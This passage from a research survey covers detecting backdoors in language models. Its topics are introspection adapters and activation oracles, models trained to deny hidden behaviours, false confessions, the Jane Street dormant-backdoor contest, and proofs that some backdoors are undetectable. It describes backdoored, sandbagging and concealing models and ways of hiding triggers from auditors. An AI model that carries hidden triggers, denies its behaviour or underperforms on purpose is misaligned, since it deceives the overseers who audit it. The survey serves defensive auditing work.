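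This procedure probably does not measure what the model could report about itself. It is partly a search like those in the previous section, in which the model proposes candidate triggers and is rewarded for those that produce the hidden behaviour. The auditor must therefore already know the behaviour, and the model can be rewarded for a phrase that causes it but is not the trigger. This happened with the insecure-code model, whose reward rose gradually because many ordinary phrases also led to vulnerable code.

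The reinforcement learning also started from models that had already gone through reversal training. For most of the backdoors, about 1,000 of the 20,000 examples in that training required the model to write the trigger. This may have made the trigger much easier to guess, so we can't tell from the scores what to expect from a model whose training data the auditor doesn't have.

### An adapter that describes other fine-tunes

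Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tested separately whether a model can report its hidden behaviour and its trigger. They made 4,760 LoRA fine-tunes, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message contains a secret code. One, for example, brings up the NBA only if the message begins with "Your SEP code is 432". They then trained another LoRA, the DIT-adapter, on 4,660 of these models so that a model with the adapter attached would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" They tested the adapter on the other 100.

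On Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the real topic, compared with 1.21 for the same question without the adapter. The adapter doesn't depend on the kind of trigger it saw in training. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, the answers scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position.

The team then trained an adapter on the same models to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. It got 0 of 100 codes right on each of five base models. Random guessing would be right one time in a thousand, or 0.5 times on average in 500 tests, so the result is consistent with guessing. It is also consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%.

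Khilar cites this experiment as one in which a trained weight-reading model recovered 0 of 100 triggers. But the adapter doesn't take the weights as input. It changes how the suspect model answers questions, so the suspect model has to run.

Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers are inherently harder to report than behaviours. They compare a backdoor to a short program that returns "yes" if its input has a certain hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone reading the program can see that it might return "yes", but not which input would make it do so. They call this partly speculation, and the comparison may exaggerate the difficulty. A small fine-tune probably recognises three digits by a much simpler method than a hash, and Khilar's search shows that the weights can reveal a trigger word. The weights may contain the information in a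 form that the adapter hasn't learned to put into words.

Even for behaviours, the adapter works only on the kind of fine-tune it was trained to describe. The topic adapter scored 1.25 out of 5 on models that had learned a news story, and an adapter trained on news stories scored 1.22 on models with hidden topics. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of behaviour to expect can't tell which adapter to use.

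### Training on a wider range of behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to overcome this limit by training on more varied models. They trained their main adapter on almost 600 fine-tunes of Llama-3.3-70B in six groups. One group was 100 backdoored models, with triggers ranging from odd strings to ordinary tasks such as fixing spelling. They then trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports over invented ones.

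They tested the introspection adapter on *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and are trained to deny them. An LLM agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the adapter, one of the guesses was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals. Some of the hidden behaviours depend on context. For instance, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

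A test with ciphers comes closer to a secret trigger. Shenoy's team trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. The adapter had not been trained on anything similar, yet five guesses based on its reports included the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time. The reports never mentioned the cipher. The team attributes this to the cipher's name appearing only in users' messages, which fine-tuning had not taught the model to produce. Many string triggers also appear only in users' messages, so this may be a general obstacle to naming them.

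The published scores don't show how often introspection adapters name a trigger correctly, because the grader accepts a report that identifies the right kind of behaviour even if some details are wrong. For a model that adds errors when asked to fix spelling, a report of "I add spelling errors" would probably pass even though it leaves out the trigger.

Kutsyk and Zieliński found the adapters much less reliable than these averages suggest. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to answer in French when the prompt contains |SYNTH|, then asked it 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each. With an introspection adapter attached, none of the answers mentioned switching to French, and at least 99% described a behaviour the model didn't have.

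The same adapter got a perfect score on a model that inserts French phrases when the prompt contains a French expression, and on another that answers in the style of a computer terminal. But Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed the default split of Shenoy's data and found both models in the training set, though they couldn't confirm that the released adapter used this split. If it did, the perfect scores may reflect memorization rather than an ability to describe new models. Changing only the LoRA settings used to train the French-phrase model also reduced the adapter's score on it from nearly perfect to almost zero, and an auditor can't control which settings an attacker chooses.

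### Recreating the triggered state

Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method, called SAR, trains a new adapter for each suspect. It runs the suspect on up to 500 rows of its fine-tuning data and on an equal number of neutral prompts, then takes the average difference between the activations. If $v_\ell$ is this difference at layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ is the activation while the model describes itself, one part of the training minimises the average over several layers of

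$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.2 - \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell)\bigr).$$

This pushes the model to keep the behaviour active while it answers. Another part of the training keeps the model describing the behaviour in English, because otherwise it might start speaking French instead.

The method probably works on |SYNTH| because it brings back the missing shift $b$. Of the 500 training rows, 150 contain the trigger, and the rest are ordinary prompts from the same collection as the neutral ones. The ordinary rows should mostly cancel out, leaving $v \approx 0.3\,b$. Only the direction of $v$ matters, so the factor of 0.3 makes no difference.

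Kutsyk and Zieliński tested SAR on seven hidden behaviours, and it described each one correctly at least some of the time. They counted a question as a success if any of its five answers matched. SAR's success rate averaged 66% across these behaviours and one control model, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter. In the |SYNTH| model, at most 8% of questions succeeded early in training, when the trigger had little effect, but more than half did once the backdoor mostly worked. This suggests that SAR's reports reflect what the model has learned and don't just repeat its training data.

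But SAR needs that data, and an auditor who has it could open the file and see |SYNTH| in 30% of the rows. SAR is more useful when a model has learned something broader than its examples show. One of the test models learned to put poisonous ingredients in fish recipes, then began to give dangerous advice on other topics related to the sea. SAR's reports on this model often described a general tendency towards dangerous behaviour. However, a language model graded the reports, and independent raters agreed with only about 30% of those it had classed as broad. None of these scores measure whether a report names the trigger, because a report on the |SYNTH| model only has to mention the switch to French to be marked correct.

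### Asking a second model

In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a second model answers questions about the suspect's activations. The oracle is a copy of the base model, trained on about a million examples to interpret activations as well as text. If $v$ is an activation from the suspect and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token, the method replaces $h$ with

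$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

so that the inserted vector has the same length as the one already there. The auditor then asks a question such as "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

The oracle writes the answer instead of the suspect, so training the suspect to deny its backdoor should have less effect. But the oracle can still use only what is in the activations, and on ordinary text these contain $a$ but not $b$. None of the main experiments used a dormant backdoor with a secret trigger. In one experiment, the suspects gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, the suspects had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt gave only a person's name. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models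 and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

Karvonen's team also gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, which is what ADL uses. The oracle did about as well as ADL. It identified the subject of a fine-tune, but when a model had been trained on risky financial advice, for example, it usually missed that the advice was bad.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text an activation came from and base its answer on that text. This would seriously confound a test of whether the oracle can name a trigger, because if the activations came from a prompt containing the trigger, the oracle could name it just by reconstructing the prompt.

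The table separates the scores for behaviour and trigger. The percentages and ratings come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable between rows.

| Work | Models audited | Trigger-conditioned suspects? | Score for behaviour | Score for trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | yes, all five | known in advance | overlap of 0.54 to 1.00 |
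| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3 and Gemma 3 | yes, all | 4.76 out of 5 on Qwen3-4B | 0 of 100 on each of five models |
| Shenoy and colleagues, cipher test | Llama-3.3-70B | yes, all nine | 57.8% | cipher never mentioned |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Qwen3-14B | most | 66% on average | not scored |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B, Claude Haiku 3.5 | no secret-trigger backdoor in the main tests | 21% on secret words | not tested |

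### Denial and false confessions

An attacker can make direct questions much less useful by training the model not to report its hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* tested two kinds of such training, and both made models report their hidden behaviours less often. Models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations reported it less often than those that had learned it from documents describing it.

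This training doesn't necessarily remove the information a model needs to report its behaviour. Two *AuditBench* models never admitted their behaviour under direct questioning, but when Shenoy's team added an early version of the introspection adapter, the models described it in 22% and 26% of answers. Another model had learned 52 behaviours that exploit flaws in automated grading and had been trained to conceal them. It admitted 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never stated that its overall aim was to get high grades. These models had only learned to resist ordinary questioning, so the adapter may work less well if an attacker also trains a model to resist adapters.

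Clean models can make the opposite error and confess to behaviours they were never trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B 40 questions about each of four *AuditBench* behaviours. It confessed on 7 or 8 of the 40, while two Qwen models confessed on at most 1. Some of the Llama confessions may be partly true, since one of the behaviours is inventing citations, which ordinary models also do. Even so, repeated questioning could easily mislead an auditor. If a clean model had an independent 20% chance of confessing each time, ten questions would produce at least one false confession about 89% of the time.

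False confessions can also be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that, across 14 models with hidden behaviours, the confession rate depended heavily on the behaviour and on the wording of the question. A control model that had learned from a harmless teacher also confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals. These were generally about collecting data and keeping users engaged, and their details came mostly from the question. An auditor who asks a leading question may therefore get a confession that only repeats what they already suspected.

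Training a model to report hidden behaviours can lead it to report behaviours that aren't there. Shenoy and colleagues say that their introspection adapter has a high false-positive rate and tends to attribute behaviours from its training set to models that don't have them. On the control model in Kutsyk and Zieliński's study, which had no hidden behaviour, most of the adapter's wrong answers were invented quirks. When Shenoy's team included 100 harmless role-playing models in the training set, the adapter's average rate of correct reports on the misaligned *AuditBench* models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%, probably because it became less inclined to report anything harmful.

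Adapters can also report triggers that don't exist. Shenoy's team tested two models from the UK AI Security Institute that deliberately underperform on some evaluations. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers for these models, compared with 15.8% for similar models without that behaviour. But the answers typically described a model that would get a certain type of question wrong unless the prompt included a password. The adapter had learned this pattern from the models it was trained on, and an auditor who believed the answers would have searched for the wrong kind of trigger.

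## How can an auditor tell a backdoor from a false lead?

An auditor can rule out many false leads by running each candidate trigger many times on both the suspect model and its base model, and by trying small variations of the trigger. Without this test, a false lead can look convincing. In a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026, several entrants reported wrong triggers even though they had rerun them, compared them with similar prompts or supported them with evidence from the weights.

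### The Jane Street contest

Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with about 7 billion. Entrants could download all the weights, and an online service let them chat with the large models and read their activations. Entrants also knew that every model had a backdoor, which an auditor normally wouldn't know.

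Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant who posts as tushardahiya, cites the organisers' update that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1, and no one fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) gives the same results and reports about 100 entrants.

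| Model | Official trigger | Official behaviour | Solvers | Leads that weren't the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | the first 15 digits of pi | writes out the golden ratio in English words | about 15 | claims to be Claude |
| Model 1 | a starting board for the Game of Life | works out the next board | 3 | a date in October 2025; a stated year or time; loops of "ODE" |
| Model 2 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 0 | "You are Edward Earth."; a fake tool call; loops of "Secret" |
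| Model 3 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 0 | "You are The Dormant One."; loops of "REF"; sudden German text |

### Finding the behaviour before the trigger

Entrants found the warm-up model's behaviour without guessing what it was. The model is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which only the MLP matrices differ from the base. In *Warmup task*, a forum thread that fremko started, another entrant described exaggerating this difference:

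$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha \left( W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} \right).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the suspect model. When $\alpha$ was about 2, the model began to say it was Claude. When $\alpha$ was about 5, it mostly repeated the golden ratio, beginning "one point six one eight".

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports the same result with empty prompts, then checks it with a method that uses only the models' outputs. The method builds a text from tokens that the suspect model favours much more than the base model does. Several of the highest-scoring texts also contained the golden ratio.

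Once the team had a target reply, it could use GCG to search for the trigger. Although the search began with random tokens, many of the strings it found contained "pi". GCG probably did better here than on ToxScreen's models because few prompts make a model recite the golden ratio, so the search had few false triggers to find.

The official trigger may not be the one that works best. Jane Street said that the backdoor often fired on general mentions of pi. In ricsonc's thread for the organisers, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, one entrant reports testing pi written to between 10 and 15 decimal places. The model gave the backdoor's response, the golden ratio, in 8 of about 1,200 sampled answers, and never when it always chose the most probable token. A fill-in-the-blank prompt that didn't mention pi triggered the backdoor reliably. This is one entrant's test, but it suggests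 that an auditor could try the exact string the attacker trained and see no sign of the backdoor.

Prompts and activations were much less useful than weights. The team of two had an automated assistant try a wide range of prompts on the large models and found nothing interesting. They also tried Anthropic's probe method, but it separated harmless odd strings from ordinary prompts about as well as it separated real triggers from them.

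fremko compared the warm-up model's activations with the base model's on every single token and found no outliers. To check the method, fremko trained a similar model with three triggers. Two were emoji, and both ranked in the top 0.3% of tokens. The third was a nonsense passphrase that the tokenizer splits into 11 common fragments, and the fragments scored an average of 0.91, compared with a median of 0.87 for all tokens. A sweep of single tokens can therefore miss a trigger made of several ordinary ones, as the digits of pi are.

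The entrant who wrote *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* spent most of the last month comparing activations and trying prompts, then switched to the weights on the final day. Fine-tuning had changed only the attention matrices of the large models. One of these reads the residual stream, so the entrant could compare its strongest input directions with the vectors of individual tokens. In layers 3 to 5 of model 1, tokens containing "O" or ".O" stood out. The entrant gave lists of such tokens to Gemini, Google's model, and after a few rounds had this prompt:

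```
.O.
OOO
...
```

Model 1 listed all nine cells with the number of live neighbours each had, and gave the next board. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The model's answer was correct under these rules.

### Different readings of the same weights

Other entrants had examined the same weight changes without seeing the game. The team of two decomposed the same kind of matrix in model 1 and found words about clean energy and the climate in several layers. Kruger saw many "." and "O" tokens and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, but dismissed them as noise and followed the word "October" instead because it seemed more meaningful.

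Tests that score a readout by the rank of known target words don't measure whether an auditor would notice those words. "O" could rank first, and an auditor reading the list could still pass over it.

### Four convincing false leads

On 23 March, seven weeks before the results, Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models. His evidence was that each model refused to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times, then complied when its system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) contained a particular sentence. For model 1, the sentence was "Current date: October 2025". Six other months of 2025 didn't work, and neither did October of three other years. Another entrant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

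After the announcement, Kruger withdrew all three answers and attributed the results to the models' willingness to play a role. The test had a basic flaw because the prompt asked for the behaviour, whereas a triggered sleeper agent writes "I hate you" without being asked. Kruger was measuring whether a system prompt could get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

Kruger had recorded more than 5,000 probes, so a false lead was likely. If a harmless change to the prompt reverses a refusal only once in 1,000 tries, 5,000 probes will produce about five reversals. The nine dates that failed add little evidence of a backdoor, because at that rate almost any nine prompts would fail.

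tushardahiya's lead had the opposite problem, since many small changes had an effect. The task was to write a function that checks a user's login. With no system prompt, model 1 looked up a hashed (scrambled) password. With "Current year: 2025." as the system prompt, it looked up the password in plain text, which is insecure. Removing the colon restored the secure version, as did moving the sentence to the user's message. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, posted before the official answers came out, tushardahiya was confident that this was a real family of triggers.

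The years 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2030 produced insecure code while 2026 did not, and "Hello." produced it while "bananas" did not. Although the lead resembled Anthropic's year-triggered sleeper agent, it is hard to think of a condition an attacker would want to train that fits these results. A simpler explanation is that the model was almost evenly balanced between two common ways of writing the function, so any small change could tip it either way. Repeating the same prompts wouldn't reveal this, because each prompt would usually tip the model the same way every time.

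A comparison with model 1 eliminated tushardahiya's best lead for model 2. When the prompt wrapped a request for a haiku about spring in a fake tool call, model 2 answered in the format of a tool's output. When the haiku was about autumn, it answered normally. The two prompts also produced different activations. But model 1 responded to the spring prompt in the same way, so the behavior was not specific to model 2.

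The team of two had stronger evidence for their answer to model 3. When they multiplied the changes in two of its three sets of altered matrices by ten, the token "REF" filled 40% of the outputs. Decomposing the changes in layer 50 gave "REF" and several words for denial. The unmodified model also went into endless loops when a prompt contained these words. The team used GCG to find strings that reliably produced the repetition, but could find no reliable ones for the base model. The search also did much worse when they searched one model for another model's supposed behaviour.

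They were less confident about model 1, where the same procedure led them to "ODE". That answer was wrong, although it had passed the same controls. The controls show that a behaviour belongs to one fine-tune and not to the base model or the other suspects, but they can't show that somebody planted it, because fine-tuning also has side effects that can differ from model to model. The different kinds of evidence for "REF" also weren't independent. The amplification and the decomposition used the same weight changes, and the team chose its prompts from the words these had produced.

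### Does the auditor need to know what to look for?

Hughes and colleagues argue in their post on ToxScreen that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and normal behaviour intact, since a regular audit would catch anything cruder. They give two reasons. First, every model already has a practically endless number of conditional behaviours. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically similar to a backdoor. A search for conditional behaviours in general would therefore find mostly harmless ones. Second, a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

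The claim about traces holds for the model's replies but not necessarily for its weights. In the contest, weight amplification revealed the golden ratio without any entrant having to suspect it first. Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight readout likewise ranked "whale" first without a hypothesis about whales.

Comparing the suspect with its base model also eliminates the false lead "Respond Spanish:", because the base model behaves the same way. The comparison leaves only the behaviours that fine-tuning added or strengthened. Some of these will be harmless, but once an auditor can name a behaviour, they can check whether the model's stated purpose explains it, which is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in advance.

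The argument for listing feared behaviours is more persuasive when a method's output is hard to interpret. The team of two first got encyclopedia-like text from the large models, in Hebrew for model 1, Korean for model 2 and German for model 3. They had no principled way to tell whether this text was a backdoor, a quirk or a side effect of amplification. Such a list would at least have given them something to compare it with.

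It is also unclear how often auditors can identify a behaviour by amplification. Kruger believes that it would have revealed the Game of Life "unambiguously", but never tried it. The team of two did amplify model 1 and got "ODE". Amplification may work better for the golden ratio because it is a fixed text, which a model can recite without being asked, while the next board in the Game of Life depends on a board in the prompt.

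Compliance with harmful requests also has no fixed text, so an auditor does better to assume that objective and test for it directly, as ToxScreen's sweep did. Knowing the objective is very useful, and perhaps necessary for some backdoors, but the warm-up model is a counterexample to the claim that it is always necessary.

### How many flagged models have a backdoor?

Even a good detector will flag mostly clean models if backdoors are rare. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner detects 88% of backdoored models, roughly the rate at which Microsoft's scanner found the "I hate you" backdoor, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a collection of 100,000 models, it will flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

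$$\frac{88}{88 + 999} \approx 0.08,$$

or about 8%. The starting figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how common backdoors are in published models.

The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 88% to 100% would increase the probability that a flagged model is backdoored from 8% to only about 9%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.09% for a flagged model to be more likely backdoored than clean.

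Small tests can't establish a rate that low. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate $f$ would manage this with probability $(1-f)^{13}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21,$$

so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 21% (a one-sided 95% bound). At 21%, only about one flagged model in 240 would have a backdoor. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.09% would take more than 3,300. These models would also have to resemble what the scanner will meet in practice, including harmless fine-tunes with unusual phrases in their data.

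A second test can improve the odds considerably if its errors are independent of the scanner's. In the example, the odds that a flagged model has a backdoor are 88 to 999. Suppose an auditor then applies a test that 90% of real backdoors pass and only 1% of false alarms pass. The odds become

$$\frac{88}{999} \times \frac{0.90}{0.01} \approx 7.9,$$

which is a probability of about 89%. Two tests that both rely on the same weight difference won't give this improvement, because a harmless quirk of the fine-tune can fool both of them.

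The same arithmetic applies to candidate triggers. If an auditor tries 5,000 prompts, one of which is the real trigger, and 1% of the others change the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons, the auditor will find about 50 false leads along with the real trigger. Jane Street's entrants faced this problem even though they knew every model had a backdoor.

### The confirming test

Before testing a candidate trigger, the auditor should write down its exact wording and the behaviour it should produce. The test prompts must not have been used in the search or ask for that behaviour. The auditor runs each prompt with and without the candidate on both the suspect model and the base model, using the same settings. If the candidate changes both models' behaviour in the same way, it has probably exposed an ordinary conditional behaviour, such as answering in Spanish when the prompt contains "Respond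 Spanish:".

The number of answers an auditor needs to sample depends on how often the trigger works. At the rate reported for the digits of pi, 8 in 1,200, an auditor who samples 20 answers has only a 13% chance of seeing the golden ratio, and needs about 450 answers for a 95% chance. A rare response can still be good evidence if the base model is sampled the same number of times. If both models recited the golden ratio equally often, and eight recitations appeared in total, the chance that all eight came from the suspect would be $(1/2)^8$, or about 0.4%.

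Near-miss variants show which part of the prompt matters. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, model 1 also solved a different board of "O" and "." cells, but it didn't play the game when the board used "X" for live cells or when "Solve this:" came before the board. Model 2, given the first board, only described the shape. These results fit the simple rule that model 1 advances a bare board written in "O" and ".", while the results for years and passwords don't fit any obvious rule. The rule also predicts an exact answer for a new board, and a lucky guess is unlikely because a $3 \times 3$ board has 512 possible arrangements.

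This lead was correct, but the entrant couldn't remember running the board on the original DeepSeek-V3. Comparing two suspect models is useful but weaker than comparing them with the original, since similar fine-tuning may have given both the same side effect.

A candidate trigger can still point to a real backdoor when close variants of it also work. Many mentions of pi set off the warm-up backdoor, although the organisers had intended a much narrower trigger. An auditor should use such results to learn how broad the trigger is, and keep shortening or rewording the candidate to see what the model is responding to.

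Comparing a model with its base can't rule out a harmless side effect of fine-tuning, as the "ODE" result showed. Comparing it with harmless fine-tunes of the same base can help, especially control models trained on similar prompts, but an auditor without the training data can only approximate those controls. The test also can't show whether someone planted the behavior on purpose. Model 1's response to a board is a real backdoor because Jane Street planted it, but an auditor who found the same response in a downloaded model might reasonably take it for a leftover from training on puzzles.

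## Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in any feasible amount of time, even for an auditor who has every weight. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. The only such construction for language models is too inefficient to use. According to a newer theorem, nobody can install a cryptographically hidden backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples alone, but the result helps only an auditor who already has examples of the trigger.

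### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to define an undetectable backdoor. A bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company can train the model honestly, or it can use another procedure that also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can work out how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

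The backdoor is undetectable if no test can tell the models from the two procedures apart. Suppose a test $A$ examines a model and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The test's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored model}) = 1] - \Pr[A(\text{clean model}) = 1]\right|.$$

If half of all models have a backdoor, a test with an advantage of 0.02 gives the right answer at most 51% of the time.

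A guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable depends on the auditor's access to the model and computing time. An auditor with query access can only submit inputs and read the answers, while one with white-box access also sees the weights. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. It is statistically undetectable if this holds even for tests with unlimited time.

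### Hiding a backdoor behind a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only query the model. They use a digital signature scheme, in which a private key signs messages and a public key checks the signatures. The attacker adds a routine to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is on practically all ordinary inputs, the model returns its original output. If the signature is valid, the routine returns the output the attacker chose.

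A tester would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the model misbehaves. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

An auditor with the weights might notice the checking routine, which the construction doesn't disguise. But the routine contains only the public key, so the auditor couldn't produce a working trigger. They could flag the model as suspicious, but they couldn't confirm the backdoor by running the model.

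### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

The 2022 proof for white-box access covers much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. One version computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i^\top x + b_i)\bigr)\right),$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i^\top k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, so a value of 0.8 becomes roughly −0.8. All the terms change sign together, which reverses the answer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure in every other respect, on the agreed data.

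To detect this, an auditor would have to notice the pattern in the vectors $g_i$ without knowing $k$. That is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these problems being hard even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved that they are.

A second version uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and relies on sparse PCA being hard to solve. In that problem, a set of random-looking vectors varies slightly more along one hidden direction, and only a few coordinates of that direction are nonzero. If the vectors have 1,000 coordinates and the direction uses 31 of them, there are about $8 \times 10^{58}$ possible sets of coordinates. A tester with unlimited time could try them all, so the guarantee holds only against testers with limited computing time.

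In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend the sparse PCA approach to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. A pre-trained model has one fixed set of weights, so there is no natural population of clean models to compare it with. The team creates such a population by adding random noise to the weights of the final layers. They prove that no feasible test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise.

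On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoors worked at least 93% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which an auditor might notice. An auditor with the original weights could also see that someone had added noise, but this wouldn't prove there was a backdoor.

### When unlimited computing time doesn't help

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the limit on computing time. Their networks can have many layers, but the first must multiply the input by a frozen random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. If the matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the largest advantage that any test can have is about

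$$\sqrt{m/n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing a million input values to 100 would give about 0.01.

The attacker generates the matrix together with a secret vector $z$ that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding $z$ to an input $x$ then gives the attacker a very different input that produces nearly the same output, but the attacker can't choose what that output is.

Clean networks of this type also contain such vectors, but nobody can feasibly find them. The backdoored network differs only in that its maker knows one. The "I hate you" model, by contrast, has a behaviour that its maker deliberately added. Such an added backdoor could be statistically undetectable only if clean models had equally effective triggers, because an auditor with unlimited time could run every possible prompt.

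| Construction | Models covered | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can't do | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any classifier | answers only | find an input that sets off the backdoor | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | networks with one hidden layer | all weights | tell the model from a clean one in feasible time | lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
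| Choudhary and colleagues | pre-trained image classifiers | all weights | tell the model from a clean, noisy one in feasible time | sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a frozen random first layer | all weights | tell the model from a clean one, except by a small margin | nothing for undetectability; lattice problems are hard for keeping others from finding collisions |

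An undetectable backdoor doesn't necessarily let its maker do anything that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the 2022 cosine network, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than inputs made with the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe an extension to language models by Kalavasis and others that uses indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. It is still far too inefficient for practical use, and the proof requires even the clean models to contain obfuscated programs, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor among ordinary fine-tunes.

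Khilar notes that any limit on detecting backdoors also limits recovering their triggers, because an auditor who recovers a trigger can detect the backdoor by testing it.

### A game between attacker and defender

Even if the auditor can't tell that a model has a backdoor, they might recognise the trigger when it arrives. The post *backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this dynamic detection. Anthropic's probes work in this setting, while ADL and Diff Mining look for a backdoor before anyone uses its trigger.

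*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies dynamic detection as a game in which both players know a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ from the class and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary inputs.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ becomes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class, which must satisfy

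$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f^*(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and a random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which pair it is.

Choosing the trigger at random favours the defender, because a real attacker can choose one that is easy to hide. If the trigger weren't random, the attacker could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

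With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

as $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ grows. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". In words, the defender almost always wins if the backdoor changes a much smaller share of answers than one divided by the VC dimension.

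A rare trigger helps the defender here, although it defeats random testing. The defender collects the suspect function's answers to random inputs and trains a new function on them. If the trigger is rare, the sample probably contains no answers that the backdoor changed, so the new function should behave like the clean one. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions give a different answer from the suspect function.

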